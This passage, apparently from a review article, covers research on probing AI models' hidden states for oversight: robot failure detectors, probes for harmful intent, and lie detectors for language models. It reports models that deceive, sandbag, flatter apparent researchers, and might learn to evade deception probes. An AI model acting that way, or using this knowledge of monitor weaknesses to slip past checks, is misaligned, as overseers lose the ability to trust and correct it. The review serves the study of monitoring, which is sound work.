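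The task also affects what information an agent keeps. The blind agents' memories were worse at recording detours, and Lambrechts and colleagues' networks discarded information that did not affect the reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching a point in a house gets no reward for remembering a person it passed on the way, even though an overseer might care most about that person. If a probe for the person failed, the overseer could not tell whether the agent had discarded the information or stored it in a form the probe could not read, as Othello-GPT did with the black and white discs.

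## Do these readouts help people oversee a working system?

The most practical test of these readouts so far is using them to warn people that a robot is about to fail. Anyone can see whether a robot finished its task, so researchers can label the data reliably and check whether a warning came in time.

### Scoring the chance of failure

According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones. The paper introduces a failure detector, also called SAFE, that reads the hidden state from a robot model's last layer at every step. A small network turns these states into a score. It learns from whole runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. In the simpler of two versions, the score at step t is

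sₜ = sigmoid(g(e₁)) + … + sigmoid(g(eₜ))

where eₜ is the hidden state at step t and g is the network, so worrying steps add up over the run.

The researchers tested SAFE on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and held some tasks out of the detector's training. The simpler version's AUROC averaged 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on the held-out tasks across four combinations of model and simulator. The best alternative, which compared each hidden state with stored ones from earlier successes and failures, averaged 0.81 and 0.74. Measures of the model's confidence in its own action tokens scored at most 0.62 on the held-out tasks.

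The researchers used conformal prediction to decide when the robot should stop. They ran the detector on a separate set of successful runs and set a limit for each step so that a new successful run should stay below the limits throughout with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.05, at most 5% of successful runs should cause a false alarm. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the limits, but the researchers set them on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. The guarantee also doesn't cap how many failures the detector misses.

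Part of SAFE's accuracy could come from how long a run lasts, because the simpler version's score can only rise during a run and failed runs often last longer. None of the main baselines used elapsed time alone. They didn't use the camera feed either, because the researchers considered a large VLM too slow to query while a robot is moving.

### Internal signals against a camera monitor

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, made that comparison with a monitor for π0.5 that trains only on successful runs. For each step t of a run that took T steps, a linear probe learns to predict the share of the run that remains, 1 − t/T. On a new run, the monitor calculates

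lag = probe's estimate − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the run should remain at step 150. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the lag is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold.

The probe was trained on 300 successful runs of six simulated tasks and tested on 600 runs, half of them failures. The strongest camera monitor was Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from robot videos. The version of FAIL-Detect shown here looks for unusual images.

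| Monitor | Input | AUROC | AUROC on tasks new to the monitor | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Hidden states | 0.909 | 0.900 | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | Hidden states | 0.930 | 0.896 | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, version with memory | Hidden states | 0.923 | 0.859 | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Camera | 0.922 | – | 72% | 550 ms |
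| Robometer, unmodified | Camera | 0.779 | – | 33% | 550 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | Camera | 0.881 | 0.667 | – | 7.3 ms |

On familiar tasks, the internal signal did not clearly beat a camera monitor that had been fine-tuned on the same tasks. Its main advantage was speed. It also held up much better than FAIL-Detect on new tasks, but those tasks were new only to the monitor. π0.5 had trained on them, so the result doesn't show how well the probe works when the robot is doing something unfamiliar. The comparison included no larger general-purpose VLM.

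The results on a real robot arm were similar. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe and 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer at telling failing moments from normal ones. However, the plain averages of their six task scores are 0.72 and 0.70. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, worse than guessing, but it scored 0.84 when they left that task out of its training. With only 20 test runs per task, the scores for single tasks are probably too noisy to interpret.

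The monitor raises an alarm only when the robot seems to be behind schedule, so it could miss an arm that makes its usual movements on time but without the object. Kim and colleagues' drawer readouts similarly showed progress in failed attempts.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the VLM at the core of π0.5. The PaliGemma probe accounted for 69% of the variation in progress, compared with 83% for the π0.5 probe, and detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93. This supports the idea that learning to act makes some facts easier to read. But π0.5 had trained on 5,000 runs from this simulator and PaliGemma on none, so familiarity with the scenes could explain part of the difference.

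### Warning while there is still time

A correct warning is of little use if it comes too late to prevent the failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed run of OpenVLA, the moment after which the robot's chance of success stayed at 10% or less. To find it, they restored the simulator to saved points in the run and let the robot continue several times from each.

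Their predictor used the average activity of sparse autoencoder features over the last 40 steps. They collected 500 runs of ten tasks and kept 95 runs for testing. Before the point of no return, the predictor's AUROC was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.79. A predictor using the original hidden states scored 0.65, with an overlapping interval. The table shows how the autoencoder version would perform at three alarm thresholds.

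| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median steps left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

None of these settings would let one person supervise many robots comfortably. Some of the predictor's accuracy may also come from recognising the task, since OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and 12% at another. Rogers and colleagues compared the predictor only with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome at each step, and report no separate result for unseen tasks.

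They also took the hidden states at the image positions in the model's first layer. These states are close to the raw images, so a monitor that used the camera images directly might do just as well. If so, the predictor would reveal little about what OpenVLA had computed from them.

### Naming what went wrong

An overseer who gets an alarm knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a system that uses named autoencoder features for both the alarm and the explanation. The researchers first choose a list of concepts, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" and "the gripper will close next". They name a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and they check the name on new runs.

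If the gripper closes short of the bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the robot misjudged the distance or closed too soon. MIND reports an early decision to close if the feature for "will close next" is on while the one for "near the bowl" is off.

The baseline was a monitor that used all the numbers in the hidden state instead of named features. In simulation, both had an AUROC of about 0.99 on π0.5, but MIND gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs and the baseline in 6%. On OpenVLA, where the test included a task that MIND had not trained on, the two performed about equally. On a real robot, MIND's main version scored 0.70 on a stove task and 0.60 on stacking cups, and both intervals included chance. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a camera monitor.

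The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. MIND identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA and 3 of 8 on the real stove task. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every stage of a task.

Even an accurate feature name can mislead someone who wants to correct the robot. When the researchers forced OpenVLA's named features to a high value, the arm moved as named for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. But on π0.5, doing the same to a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move that way less often, in 6% of steps instead of 36%.

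A list of features can also leave out something the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's hidden states with an autoencoder's reconstructions, which preserved at least 91% of the variation. The robot's success rate still fell from 68% to 35% when the last layer was replaced, and almost to zero for three earlier layers. Another model, π0.5, kept working normally. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's movements into the wrong step of its action scale and then accumulate.

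### From movements to purposes

"The gripper will close next" describes a very short-term intention that anyone can check a moment later, but an overseer also needs to know what a movement is for. Karne and Balaji (2026) ran the closest test of this on robot models in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They gave two models ordinary kitchen instructions with harmful reasons attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They stated each harmful reason bluntly, stated it as a fact, or only implied it, and paired it with a harmless reason of similar length.

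π0.5 completed the task in 95 to 97% of runs whatever the reason. OpenVLA-OFT failed whenever the instruction included any reason, harmful or not, apparently because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. Neither robot can refuse, so a monitor has to catch such requests.

Linear probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language models and VLMs behind these robots. Robot training weakened the separation. Between PaliGemma and π0.5, AUROC fell by 0.20 for implied harm and by 0.03 for explicit harm. In OpenVLA-OFT's family, it fell by 0.27 for implied harm and by 0.14 for explicit harm. When used as a monitor, the probe on π0.5 flagged 12% of the instructions with implied harm, while people recognised the harm in 82% of them.

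A classifier that only counted words also scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the near-perfect probes may have relied on vocabulary. Vocabulary can't explain why the scores fell, because every model received the same text. The models may still encode the information in a form that a linear probe misses. Karne and Balaji also can't separate the effect of robot training in general from that of fine-tuning on a few simulated tasks.

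Both this study and the one on task progress used PaliGemma and π0.5, although with different fine-tuning. Robot training made it easier to read out how far along a task was and harder to read out the purpose of a request. A robot has to represent its progress, but it turns on a stove with the same movements whether someone wants to cook dinner or burn a person.

These probes also read the purpose of the person giving the instruction. They don't test whether a robot model has a harmful aim of its own.

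### Probes for deception

Almost all the evidence on concealed beliefs comes from text models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, then trained linear probes to tell the arguments apart. Probe accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% in those with 7 billion or more, and above 90% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Small models were also worse at arguing for a wrong answer, which may explain part of the trend.

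Because the researchers chose which answer each model defended, a probe could succeed by detecting a wrong answer rather than an attempt to mislead. Boxo and colleagues doubt that defending an assigned answer counts as true deception. They also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another probe on what remained, which revealed nearly 100 usable directions in some models. With so many usable directions, training can easily produce a probe that works only on its training data.

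In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on these new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the hidden states contained the information needed to detect the deception.

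The researchers then had another language model describe the main directions along which the hidden states varied, and kept the ones that seemed to capture a general contrast. This raised the weaker insider-trading score to 0.88 but the sandbagging score only to 0.66.

### Lies that come from training

Lies that a prompt requests may differ from lies a model has learned to tell. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute compared the two in *Did you lie?* They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and kept only responses where the written reasoning showed a belief that contradicted the answer. One version believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

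The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The comparison favours that model, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Across 31 models, all the detectors worked better on prompted lies from more capable models, but nobody has shown that this trend holds for trained-in lies.

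Cooney and colleagues also corrected an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set the threshold for their deception probe. After the correction, the share of deceptive responses the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

A probe can also seem to detect lies when it is only detecting their wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested probes on cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it could answer. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.92, without using any hidden states. The researchers therefore compared lies and honest denials that used the same sentence. In this comparison, the three main directions they had derived from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random directions in two of the four models.

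They had more success with a direction for knowledge. To find it, they inserted the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the two sets' average hidden states. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Rift* (2026), a probe built on a Qwen model detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The signal carried over between languages after the researchers matched the length of honest and deceptive prompts. *AgentDecept* (2026) extends deception probes to agents that use tools, with separate targets for stating falsehoods, concealing facts and giving evasive answers.

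### Deception by models that see or act

No published probes seem to test whether a VLM is deliberately misleading people about a picture, or whether a VLA is concealing a goal. Probes that flag unreliable VLM answers don't test for this, since a model can be wrong without trying to mislead anyone. Searches for "multimodal deception detection" can also turn up work such as *DecepGPT* (2026), which uses video and sound to catch people who lie.

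An agent can conceal its aims without saying anything. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes agents trained to choose actions that suit several goals equally well, so that an observer can't tell which goal they are pursuing. A camera monitor couldn't tell either, so a probe for the goal would add more here than it does for a dropped pot, which a camera can record.

Researchers have also done little to directly test readouts of a model's beliefs about its supervisors. One of Cooney and colleagues' models gives flattering feedback when the user appears to be a researcher at Anthropic, and balanced feedback to everyone else. They used detectors to test whether the model lied about this habit, but not whether it believed that a researcher was present. An overseer would need both readings to know when to distrust the model's behaviour.

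### Why an objection is harder to read than a cup

To pick up a cup, a robot has to represent where the cup is, but it may never need to represent whether the user would object to its plan. Two users can also disagree about the same plan, so "the user would object" has no single correct label.

Researchers can move a cup and check the probe again, but they can't be as confident that they have given a model a particular belief. To show that a model is lying, they first have to show what it believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some other method can reveal. These tests would leave out any model that conceals its beliefs from every method.

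Training can also make a probe less reliable. A cup doesn't change to avoid detection, but a model rewarded for passing a deception probe might learn representations that the probe misses. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, so even the low scores they report could overstate how well the detectors would work after such training.

### Why success in ordinary runs is not enough

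Oversight is most valuable in situations nobody prepared for, where the patterns a probe learned may no longer hold. On the cup-stacking task, the best version of MIND caught every attempt that failed on the second cup. It missed every attempt that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

Alarm thresholds can fail even when a probe still carries some information. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. On lies the model had been trained to tell, the probe on the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy at that threshold was close to chance. Al Zami and colleagues found a probe that ranked false denials of knowledge well but flagged none of them at its usual threshold.

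False alarms are a bigger problem when lies are rare. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using thresholds that flag 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of lies on any model. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and 100 of them are lies. A detector that caught 47% of the lies would miss 53 of them and flag about 1,000 honest answers, so an overseer would have to check more than 20 honest answers for every lie found.
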